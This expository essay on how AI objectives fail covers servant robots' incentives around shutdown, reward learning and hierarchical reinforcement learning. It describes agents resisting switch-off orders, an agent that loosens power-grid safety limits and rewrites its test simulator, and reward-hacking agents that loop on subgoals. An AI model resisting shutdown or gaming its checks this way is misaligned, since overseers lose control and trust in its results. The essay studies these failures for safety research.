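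The third possible objective is to do what each requester means, placing no value on future requests. A cup of coffee is worth 1 to this servant as long as the requester wants it, and once the cup arrives, the servant can gain nothing more. It has no reason to create requesters or to silence them. If it is switched off during the errand, it loses at most 1. Disabling someone to prevent that loss would normally fail to fulfil the request, because the requester didn't mean the coffee to be fetched that way. Here matthewp's free safeguards do apply, because the servant's higher objective is only to understand the request and carry it out.

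Long requests give the servant more reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a cure for Alzheimer's takes 300 days of work and the servant has a 0.001 chance of being switched off on each of them. It finishes with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. Making sure that it stays on would add 0.26, which is 26 times what the coffee robot gains from the button. Whether it resists then depends on whether it understands that the person who asked for a cure didn't want one if it meant losing control of the servant.

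Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* concerns a similar kind of agent, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to which people give limited tasks. Its open problems include how to build an agent that could paint all cars pink without also transforming everything else it could ever reach. It also lists a design called a "behaviorist genie", which is not allowed to model minds in too much detail. That restriction would be awkward for a servant that has to work out what people mean, because modeling the requester better makes it less likely to bring the wrong thing.

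### A request to stop

An order to stop is also a request. Suppose the owner asks the servant to switch itself off for good, when it could otherwise fulfil one request a day, starting tomorrow. The table shows the total it expects, ignoring the occasional failures.

| Objective | If it obeys | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the number of requests fulfilled | 1 | 99 |
| Leave none unfulfilled, ignoring requests made while it is off | 0 | −1 |
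| Leave none unfulfilled, counting requests made while it is off | −99 | −1 |
| Do what each requester means | 1 | 0 |

A servant that maximizes the number of requests it fulfils refuses an order to shut down, because obeying would fulfil that request but prevent it from fulfilling any later ones. It would readily stop fetching a particular cup of coffee, since an order to stop takes no time to fulfil. It might even start vacuuming at midnight so that someone tells it to stop, which would give it another request to fulfil.

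The servant that does what people mean obeys in both cases, as long as only one person is making requests. If Alice is waiting for coffee when Bob asks the servant to switch itself off, it can fulfil only one of the two requests. The designers have to decide whose request takes priority. They could give every request to stop priority, but that would be an extra rule on top of the aim of doing what people mean.

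### How much a designer would have to specify

Isnasene thought that most ways of defining the servant's objective would turn out badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about how much information a designer would need to supply to avoid this. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, however the agent brought them about. Training a robot to imitate a waiter's movements doesn't use a consequentialist objective, because it scores the actions themselves.

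In the model, every possible outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, but the designer can't write all of these rewards down, so they give the agent a proxy reward before it has learned anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set somewhere between the results of two agents. The first acts with no information about its environment or about what people want. It is useless but harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and stays on the floor. The second is a superintelligent robot that skilfully maximizes an arbitrary reward function. It is far worse, since it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

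They measure the designer's contribution by the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. This is the number of bits the proxy conveys about what people want, and it can't exceed the length of the designer's message. A million answers to yes-or-no questions, for example, convey at most a million bits.

Let *t* be the safety threshold and *b* the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this highest. If the agent is to perform at or above the threshold, the proxy must convey at least

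(1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))] bits.

With *t* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4. If *p* is one in a thousand, the designer must supply at least 4,000 bits, and if *p* is one in a billion, at least 4 billion.

The factor 1/*p* is there because the designer doesn't know what will be possible. Suppose a robot might be in any of 1,000 kitchens, each allowing different outcomes. A designer who describes one safe outcome has probably described something that can't happen in the actual kitchen. To be safe, the designer needs to describe one for every kitchen.

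The paper's main example is an agent that writes and runs software for a company. An outcome here is the whole record of what the agent will observe, including people's future requests. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient set of alternatives might contain millions or billions. In one version, the agent runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. As with the coffee robot's penalties, forbidding these two tricks would still leave others.

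The theorem depends on two strong conditions. What people want must be independent of what turns out to be possible, and the true reward of each outcome must be independent of the reward of every other. Under the second condition, an agent that knows people like getting their coffee at 9:00 could infer nothing about whether they would like it at 9:01. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and prove another version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and only the rewards of different groups are independent. The number *p* then refers to the most attainable group.

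They argue that *p* would still be tiny, but they show this only for the case where the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A group such as "the requester has coffee and nobody is hurt" doesn't fit that case. A capable robot could reach some outcome in that group in almost any kitchen, so *p* would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to about 4 bits. The estimate in terabytes is doubtful for a similar reason. Describing a complete outcome may take terabytes, but if one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes only about ten bits.

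One could answer that the coffee group doesn't have a single reward, since the robot may have flooded the cellar on its way to the machine. Whether the theorem should worry us depends largely on this point. If a short description covers what people care about, a designer may be able to supply enough information, but if every short description leaves out something a powerful optimizer would sacrifice, the number of bits needed could be enormous.

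### Holding the optimizer back

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They have the agent pursue the proxy but penalize it for moving away from the harmless policies it could have chosen with no information. A number λ sets the weight of the proxy relative to this penalty. However few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent do better than the uninformed policies. The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually turn out.

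A small example shows why a moderate λ can help. Suppose 500,000 policies do nothing useful, another 500,000 fetch the coffee, and one fills the basement with easy requesters. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10. Under the penalty, the agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to *e* raised to λ times its proxy reward.

| λ | Chance of filling the basement | Average true reward |
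|---|---|---|
| 0 | about one in a million | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 99.1% | −0.98 |

At λ = 1 the agent fetches coffee more often than it would by chance, and it seldom finds the basement policy. At λ = 2 it almost always finds that policy. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the setting, and in this example doubling λ turns an improvement into a disaster. Developers of language models do something similar when they keep a model close to its earlier version during further training, or stop the training early, which also limits how useful the model can become.

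### Which servants the theorem covers

The servant that maximizes the number of requests fulfilled and the one that leaves none unfulfilled both fit the model. Each has a fixed rule for scoring outcomes, and the requests are part of the outcome. New requests don't change the rule. If the theorem's other conditions hold, a short rule of this kind contains too little information about what people want for a sufficiently capable agent to follow it safely.

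For the servant that does what each requester means, the answer depends on how its designers build it. If they train a model of what people mean, freeze it and have the servant maximize the model's score for outcomes, the servant has a fixed consequentialist objective like the others, even if the score is called "what the requester meant". If the servant instead keeps revising its idea of what is wanted as people answer its questions and react to what it does, it falls outside the theorem, which applies only when the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. A servant whose designers score its actions directly, for instance by how closely they match a human assistant's, also falls outside the theorem.

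The theorem also doesn't directly cover a model that has finished training and no longer learns. Such a model isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it, though some researchers fear that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave for later work the questions of when these models are safe and when continually updating the objective would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

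## Learning systems that reward their own subgoals

A servant that turns "fetch the coffee" into a smaller decision problem has to learn to solve it, and its designers must choose the reward it learns from. They can reward the errand itself, as with the coffee robot, or only what the errand contributes to the higher objective. Engineers have faced this choice since the early 1990s in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a long task by dividing it into subtasks. In many of their systems, one part of the agent chooses subgoals to increase the overall reward, and another part earns a separate reward for reaching the subgoal it is given.

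### Obeying a mistaken order

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton modelled a learning system on a feudal estate, with a stack of learning programs called managers and sub-managers. Each manager sets a task for the sub-manager below it, which sets a smaller task for the next one down, and only the lowest level acts in the world. Every program learns to maximize the reward it gets from the level above.

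Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, even if the order was a mistake. The sub-manager gets no reward if it fails to carry out the order but happens to produce what the manager needed. Under a second rule, "information hiding", the sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager was given.

Suppose a manager has to get coffee and tells its sub-manager to go to the kitchen, but the coffee machine is in the hall that day. The sub-manager is rewarded for reaching the kitchen, while the manager gets no coffee and no reward. Reaching the kitchen is therefore a reward of its own for the sub-manager, but for the manager it is a decision made to get coffee. The manager can learn from the failure to give a different order, and the sub-manager has had useful practice in reaching the kitchen. Reward hiding is meant to let the lower levels become competent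 in this way before the top level has ever succeeded.

Dayan and Hinton tested the system in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they repeatedly divided into quarters. Each level could order the one below to move to a neighbouring region or to search for the goal within the current one. At first the system needed more steps than an ordinary learner without levels, because many of its moves did not carry out any order. Later it learned much faster. When the researchers moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old place but then found the new one quickly.

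Little effort went into tuning the learning settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The system also learned moves that the current goal never required, such as crossing between two quarters far from the goal. This practice helps only if the goal changes.

### What an option is worth

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a more general way to describe subtasks, called options. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. For example, "open the door" can start wherever there is a door and stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.

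In the kitchen with four states, "fetch the coffee" can be an option that starts at the desk and stops on delivery. It is worth 8.1, the same as standing at the desk was before. Bundling the steps makes the agent decide less often but adds no reward. An agent that only chooses among ready-made options therefore needs no separate reward for any of them.

A separate reward becomes useful when the agent has to learn the option's policy. Sutton and colleagues assign a "subgoal value" to each state where the option may end, and train the option to maximize the ordinary reward along the way plus this value at the end. They demonstrated the method in a grid of rooms connected by hallways, where each option had a subgoal value of 1 for one hallway and 0 for every other way out of the room. The agent moved at random and received no ordinary reward, but it still learned how to reach each hallway, and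 its estimates approached the correct values. The researchers chose the subgoals themselves and left open where an agent should get them.

### A reward that stays out of the total

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls the separate reward a pseudo-reward. In MAXQ, a programmer defines each subtask by when it ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for how good each way of ending is. Dietterich usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 for endings that reached the subgoal and to a large negative number, such as −100, for the rest.

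The main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. The task has two subtasks, "get the passenger" and "put the passenger down", and both use a third, "navigate". In one situation the taxi needs two actions to get the passenger and eight more to deliver them, so the trip is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ calculates this as −2 for getting the passenger plus 12 for everything afterwards. Getting the passenger has a negative value by itself, and the taxi does it only because of the 12 that follows.

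The pseudo-reward isn't part of this sum. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that the learning algorithm keeps two value estimates for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and shapes the subtask's policy, while the other leaves it out. The robot that waited beside the coffee machine forever did so because its extra reward counted towards its total. MAXQ avoids this failure because the parent task counts only ordinary reward, so a subtask that wastes time looks like a bad choice however much pseudo-reward it brings.

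MAXQ also differs from the feudal system in that its subtasks learn from the ordinary reward as well as the pseudo-reward. Suppose the designers penalize the robot by 20 for breaking a vase, and a route that breaks it saves three steps. A MAXQ subtask learns to take the longer route because the penalty is part of the ordinary reward. A feudal sub-manager learns to do so only if its manager passes the penalty on.

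### The near door and the far door

A pseudo-reward can still lead to a worse result overall. Suppose the robot is in a room with two doors, and each step gives a reward of −1. The near door is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the coffee, and the far door is 4 steps from the robot and 3 from the coffee. The robot has one subtask for leaving the room and another for walking from the door to the coffee.

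| Door | Total steps | Score for leaving, if both doors have pseudo-reward 0 | Score for leaving, if each door's pseudo-reward is its later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 + 10 = 12 | −2 | −2 − 10 = −12 |
| Far | 4 + 3 = 7 | −4 | −4 − 3 = −7 |

If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the robot leaves by the near door and walks 12 steps. This behaviour is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy maximises that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns as much ordinary reward as any policy the hierarchy allows, and here it takes 7 steps. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible, because the hierarchy can rule out useful actions. For example, if it lets the robot pick up cups only in the kitchen, the robot will leave behind a clean cup on the desk.

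Dietterich's example is a maze with the same structure, and his remedy sets each exit's pseudo-reward to the value of what comes after it. In the table these values are −10 and −3, and with them the robot chooses the far door. A rough guess may also work. From the robot's starting point, it is enough to make the near door's pseudo-reward more than 2 lower than the far door's. But if the robot starts 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one, the total is 11 through the near door and 10 through the far one. A guess that makes the near door 3 worse then gives scores of −4 and −7, so the robot takes the longer route through the near door. The true difference of 7 gives the right choice from every starting point.

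Programmers seldom know these values, since they are part of what the agent is supposed to learn. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, and replaces the guesses with the computed values. Repeating this eventually produces the hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take longer than solving the whole problem without subtasks.

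More specific subtasks can also solve the problem. If the robot has one subtask for each door instead of a single subtask for leaving the room, neither pseudo-reward has to rank the doors. The level above compares 2 + 10 with 4 + 3 and chooses the far door. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) similarly suggests making the relevant facts, such as the destination, part of the subtask's definition in MAXQ. The separate reward then does no harm, because the door is chosen by the level whose reward covers the whole walk.

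Some badly defined subtasks leave the level above with no good choice. Suppose the subtask for the second room in Dietterich's maze succeeds when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves that room. From most squares, the quickest way to succeed is to step back into the first room. The subtask for the first room then sends the robot out again, and it goes back and forth forever, completing a subtask every time. The overall objective is correct, but the programmer divided it into subtasks badly. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make. Counting only reaching the goal as success fixes the problem in this maze, but similar faults can be hard to avoid in larger problems.

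### What the extra steps buy

The robot that takes the near door walks five extra steps because its subtask for leaving the room doesn't take into account where the coffee is. For the same reason, the robot can reuse that subtask to fetch the post or the laundry.

In the taxi problem, which has 500 states and six actions, a learner without subtasks has to estimate 3,000 values. Navigation depends only on which of 25 squares the taxi is in and which of four places it is heading for. With four moves to choose from, that makes 400 values, which the learner uses both for fetching passengers and for delivering them.

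In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than an ordinary learner when its subtasks could leave out irrelevant information in this way. When they couldn't, it did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning each subtask without information about the goal it serves. Dayan and Hinton faced the same trade-off, because a sub-manager with access to its manager's own orders could sometimes take a shortcut, but if every level had all the information, each would face a problem as large as the whole task.

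Whether reusing a subtask is worthwhile depends on how many times the robot repeats the errand. If reuse saves 1,000 steps of learning but adds 5 steps to each trip, it saves steps overall until the 200th trip. After that, learning the route to the coffee from scratch would have taken fewer steps.

### Calling off an errand

A MAXQ subtask normally keeps control until it finishes, like a subroutine. If the person cancels the coffee while the robot is carrying the cup, the delivery subtask continues, because its pseudo-reward depends only on the cup's arrival. A robot whose top-level objective is the request robot's can therefore behave like the coffee robot until its current subtask ends.

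Sutton and colleagues let the agent interrupt an option when switching to another is worth more than continuing. Suppose the robot is one step from delivering the cup, can't come back for the coffee later, and has another errand worth 8.1. Before the cancellation, continuing is worth 10 + 0.9 × 8.1, or about 17.3, and switching is worth 8.1. After the cancellation, continuing only delays the next errand and is worth about 7.3, so the robot switches.

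Dietterich describes a similar method, in which the agent chooses again from the top of the hierarchy at every step. This requires more exploration, computation and memory, because the upper levels have to learn the value of every state the agent might be in while pursuing a subgoal. Both methods were meant to improve performance, but they also make a subgoal a decision that the agent can reverse.

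The lower level can still have an incentive to resist when its subtasks can be interrupted. If an interrupted subtask loses its pseudo-reward and the robot is interrupted during training, the subtask's policy can earn more pseudo-reward by preventing interruptions, for instance by closing the door on the owner. This is the coffee robot's incentive on a smaller scale. If the robot is never interrupted during training, the policy has no opportunity to learn to prevent interruptions.

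### Subtasks with no reward of their own

Designers can also do without pseudo-rewards. In the option-critic method, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, the agent uses only the overall reward to learn what each option does and when it stops. In the room with two doors, training the option for leaving also takes into account the steps after the door, so the robot takes the far door if learning succeeds.

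Bacon and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. The agent with options recovered faster than agents without them, which shows that subtasks can be reusable even without rewards of their own. But the options tended to shrink to a single step, because single actions are enough for optimal behaviour and the overall reward doesn't favour longer options. So when the researchers trained agents on Atari games, they added a small bonus for continuing an option. A pseudo-reward for leaving the room, by contrast, keeps that behaviour together as a recognizable unit.

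LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine in which each level has a cost, which works like a negative reward. The machine predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost. An upper level might plan to be in the kitchen and then back at the desk with a full cup. Each of these conditions sets a cost for the level below, and that cost is high while the robot is far from meeting the condition. The upper level sets the lower level's goals, as in a feudal order, but those goals last only as long as the plan. If the robot plans again after someone withdraws the request for coffee, the cost of not having coffee disappears.

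The design's cost also has a part that training can't change. This part can include safety terms of the kind LeCun had called for in the debate with Russell and later called guardrails. A guardrail that applies at every level protects the vase even when an instruction from a higher level doesn't mention it. But designers still have to foresee what needs protecting, which was Russell's objection in 2019. LeCun's paper reports no experiments with the architecture it proposes, so it doesn't show how well such terms would work.

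### Rewarding how a subtask gets done

So far the separate reward has been a training aid, but people may also care how a robot carries out a subtask, or in what order it does several. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a reward at each of two levels. The upper-level reward depends on the current state, the subtask the agent has just finished and the one it chooses next. The lower-level reward depends on the state, the action and the current subtask. The paper compares these two rewards with a "flat" reward, which depends only on state and action.

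Two-level rewards can provably express instructions that flat rewards can't. Suppose a robot moves apples and eggs to the sink, and its owner wants it to alternate between them. After delivering either one, it may be in exactly the same state. A flat reward must then give its next action the same score in both cases, so it can't encourage the robot to fetch an egg after an apple and an apple after an egg. A two-level reward can, because it also depends on the previous subtask. The same reasoning applies to an instruction to avoid a stool only on errands that involve eggs.

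The proof depends on the state leaving out the previous and current subtasks. If the designers added them, a flat reward could express both instructions. Qian and colleagues add the previous subtask to the state when they prove that standard methods can learn from the upper reward. The result therefore shows that a robot's reward needs this information, and a hierarchy is a convenient way to supply it.

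Their experiments support this reading. They used the language model GPT-4o to write reward functions from instructions in plain English, then trained agents on these rewards, and others on rewards written by experts, in three simulated environments. In the rescue environment, an agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. In the household, it had to alternate between apples and eggs. In the salad kitchen, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. The table shows how many agents followed their instructions perfectly. For rewards written by GPT-4o, it counts only agents that completed the task.

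| Environment | Flat, by GPT-4o | Two-level, by GPT-4o | Flat, by experts | Two-level, by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 12.5% | 69% | 0% | 80% |
| Household | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Salad kitchen | 10% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

In the salad kitchen, the state shows which vegetables the agent has already chopped, so a flat reward can express the instruction. The experts' flat reward worked every time, but GPT-4o rarely wrote a correct one because it had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion. With two levels, it could refer to the subtask "chop onion" directly. The hierarchy made a correct reward much easier to write in this environment, though it didn't increase the range of instructions a reward could express.

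Thirty people also watched videos from the rescue environment or the salad kitchen and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. For the chopping order, the average rating was 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with flat ones.

### Wrong subgoals and vague ones

Language models can also propose the subgoals. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) studied how much harm a bad subgoal does, using TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft in which a player crafts a target item from simpler ones. They showed a language model 50 example games, and it wrote a program that divides any game into subgoals, such as having six birch planks. They then trained one small network, the "manager", to propose subgoals that lead to the target item, and another, the "employee", to reach whatever subgoal it was given.

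The pair crafted the target item in 56% of games, compared with 28% for a network with no subgoals. The language model's subgoals were often hard to interpret, but clearer, hand-designed subgoals raised success only to 58%.

Wrong subgoals hurt performance much more. When Lu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with other names, success fell to 9%, far below the result with no subgoals. When they replaced every name, it fell to 2%. Like Dayan and Hinton's sub-manager, the employee earned its reward for following orders, even though those orders no longer served the game's objective.

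Bad orders were only part of the cause, because the employee also often failed to carry out the orders it was given. With a quarter of the names replaced, it reached only 29% of its subgoals. Even small failure rates matter when an item needs several subgoals in a row. An employee that reaches each subgoal 90% of the time completes four in a row about 66% of the time. If it reaches each one 80% of the time, that falls to about 41%.

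Training the manager on the final result helped compensate for a weak employee, because the manager learned to propose subgoals that this employee could reach. When the researchers instead gave the employee a fixed list of subgoals from a successful game, it succeeded only 24% of the time, because nothing changed the plan after a failure.

### Language models that set their own subgoals

In SCOPE, the employee still has its own reward. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only the reward for the whole task to train a single language model that both sets subgoals and carries them out. At every turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which action to take next.

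The difficulty is working out which of these decisions deserves credit for the final result. HiPER evaluates the choice of a subgoal by the reward that comes during and after it. It evaluates each action by whether expected reward rises under the current subgoal. For the last action before a switch, expected reward includes the value of the situation in which the model chooses its next subgoal. The method therefore takes account of what follows a subgoal, as the 7-step robot takes account of what lies beyond the door. It evaluates a switch by comparing the value of choosing a new subgoal with the value of continuing the old one, much as Sutton and colleagues do when they interrupt an option.

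Peng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method completed 97.4% of the chores and 83.3% of the shopping tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for the best earlier method. Success rose more on chores that involve finding and placing two objects, from 79.2% to 95.5%. The model switched subgoals often early in training but later learned to keep one for several turns. It therefore avoided switching at every step, which option-critic had needed a bonus to prevent.

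In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model also learns from the reward for the whole task, but it loses points for certain obvious faults, such as naming an object that isn't there, repeating an action that keeps producing the same response, or ending a subgoal on a failed action in a game that it eventually wins. The model gets no bonus for completing a subgoal, so it can't raise its score by inventing easy ones. The researchers penalize only clear errors, partly to reduce the risk that the model learns to exploit the extra scoring.

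HIPIF also shortens the model's record of each finished subgoal so that old details don't interfere with later steps. This resembles the information hiding in feudal learning, where a sub-manager on its way to the kitchen has no information about the coffee. The language model, however, reads the original request along with its current subgoal before every action, so it can detect when the subgoal no longer fits the request.

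## An agent rewarded for means as well as ends

In MAXQ, the programmer knows which part of the reward is the pseudo-reward and can keep it out of the total. Nobody can take that precaution without knowing that the reward function rewards a means. Developers can easily reward a means unknowingly when they train a reward function on people's choices, because people choose many things only for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the paper about Alice and her vegetables, that even a slight error of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

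### Mixing reward with value

Their name for the error is conflation. Let *r* be the true reward function, *V* the value function under the best policy, and *r̂* the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

*c* *r̂* + *k* = (1 − β) *r* + β *V*

for some positive number *c*, some constant *k*, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers *c* and *k* only change the proxy's scale and starting point, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.06 the proxy is 94% reward and 6% value, and at β = 1 it is the value function itself.

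The agent in the paper runs forever and doesn't discount later rewards, so its total reward could be infinite. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare policies by their average reward per step. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from that state onward, above the average. Unlike the values in the four-state kitchen, this value includes the reward for the state itself.

The paper uses a three-state MDP to test whether slightly conflating means and ends is harmless, or even helpful. It might seem helpful because a bonus for useful steps should encourage the agent to do the task as a person would.

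### Three states

At each step the agent can choose to move or stay.

| State | True reward | If it moves | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | *M* | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

In a simple example, a robot waits for someone to order coffee, runs a noisy machine, and delivers the cup. Each step of noise gives a reward of −1, and delivering the coffee gives a reward of *M*. If *M* = 100 and an order arrives with probability ε = 0.01 at each step, the robot waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the machine and one delivering. The cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. In general, the average reward per step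 is ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the machine, where it assigns 5 instead of −1. The intended cycle then earns a proxy reward of 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while running the machine forever earns 5 per step. So the robot starts the machine when the first order arrives and never delivers the coffee. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

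The proxy reward for delivering coffee is still 20 times the reward for running the machine. But the robot can deliver coffee on only one step in 102, while it can run the machine on every step. The proxy's error of 6 therefore adds only 6/102 (about 0.06) to the average reward per step for the intended cycle, but the full 6 to the average for staying at the machine.

The robot stays at the machine if the proxy assigns that state a reward above 0.99, so 5 is far more than needed. Conflating reward with value can easily raise the machine's proxy reward above this threshold, because the machine has the lowest reward of the three states but a very high value. If the common state's value is set to 0, the machine's is about 97.1 and delivery's is about 99.0. The proxy that assigns 5 has a degree of conflation of about 6%, but 2.1% is enough to trap the robot.

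How much conflation the robot can tolerate depends on how often orders come in. The table keeps *M* at 100.

| Chance of an order per step | True average of the intended cycle | Proxy reward at the machine that traps the robot | Degree of conflation that traps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | above 0.99 | above about 2% |
| 0.1 | 8.25 | above 9.1 | above about 12% |
| 0.5 | 24.75 | above 33.3 | above about 58% |

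Theorem 1 in the paper covers every degree of conflation. If β is always at least some positive number β₀, then for large enough *M* and small enough ε, any policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof shows that ε < β₀/3 and *M* > 9/β₀² are enough. For a conflation of 1%, that means fewer than one order in 300 steps and a cup worth more than 90,000. The first row of the table shows that failure can begin well before ε and *M* reach those limits.

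So any degree of conflation, however small, is unsafe in some version of the example, though it may be harmless in others. Marklund and colleagues' later theorem on fixed objectives concerns very capable agents, but this failure requires only that an agent can compare two averages.

### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

The robot's designers didn't have to choose the number 5 themselves. In a common method of reward learning, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the clip they prefer from each pair. The method models the probability that they pick one clip over the other as σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the first clip's total reward minus the second's. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being picked.

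But people may also consider the state the agent is in when a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues use a model of choice in which a person adds the rewards before each clip's last state to the value of that state.

In the kitchen with four states, one clip shows the robot walking from the desk to the coffee machine, and the other shows it staying at the desk. Neither clip contains any reward, but the machine has a value of 9 and the desk 8.1. A person who chooses by those values picks the walk with probability σ(0.9), or about 71%. The program is built on the assumption that choices depend only on the rewards in the clips, so it assigns standing at the machine a reward 0.9 higher than standing at the desk. The person liked the walk because it was on the way to coffee, but the program treats being at the machine as rewarding in itself.

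Theorem 2 generalizes this. It assumes unlimited data, comparisons between two single steps from the same state, and enough comparisons to link every pair of states, directly or through other states. The learned reward *r̂* then differs from the value function *V* only by a constant, so β = 1.

Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. For any ε between 0 and 1, the agent ends up with a true average of −1 whenever *M* > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). If ε = 0.01, this happens for any *M* above about 1.01, so the agent fails in this way for almost any cup worth the noise of making it.

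With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause the same problem. Their theorems assume that people know every state's exact value, which real people don't. Still, there is evidence that people look ahead when they give feedback. The published version of the Marklund paper describes a 2015 study by Ho and others in which people often gave feedback on how good an action was compared with the best one available. An agent that treated this feedback as reward could end up staying in states that earned it nothing.

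### Which tasks are vulnerable

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often return to the states with high reward and can often return to states that have high value but rewards well below average. Delivering coffee fits the first description when orders are rare, and running the machine fits the second.

Their most concrete evidence comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as it climbs. The agent could stay on the top rung indefinitely, but completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. In *Private Eye*, another Atari game in the study, the agent was supposed to jump up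 to a window and catch the suspect hiding there. Instead it kept moving left and right below the window, which earned it learned reward but no points in the game.

One of the paper's two hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose patients to the thoughts that trigger a compulsion, such as hand-washing, and ask them to resist the compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function trained on people's choices between transcripts might reward each short success. Since a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the AI could get more reward by asking for one-minute successes forever.

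A company would presumably notice this and correct it. Marklund and colleagues answer that the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need another correction. This resembles Russell's objection to safeguard terms in the coffee debate, but the cause is different. The coffee robot finds loopholes in a list of prohibitions, while the therapist earns its reward from things its designers do want, but only as steps toward a cure.

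The other example concerns shutdown. If people ultimately want an agent to switch itself off, steps towards shutdown have high value, and a conflated proxy gives some reward for taking them. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That seems slightly wrong, because the proxy rewards the steps towards shutdown, and staying on is only a means of collecting more of that reward.

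The paper acknowledges that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example and that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. It leaves a more general theorem and experiments in realistic environments for later work. The example proves that slight conflation can make an agent fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

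### When rewarding a subgoal is safe

Designers reward subgoals, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first the researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal.

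Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the problem to a bicycle moving along four places in a row, with the goal just past the last. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designers add a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

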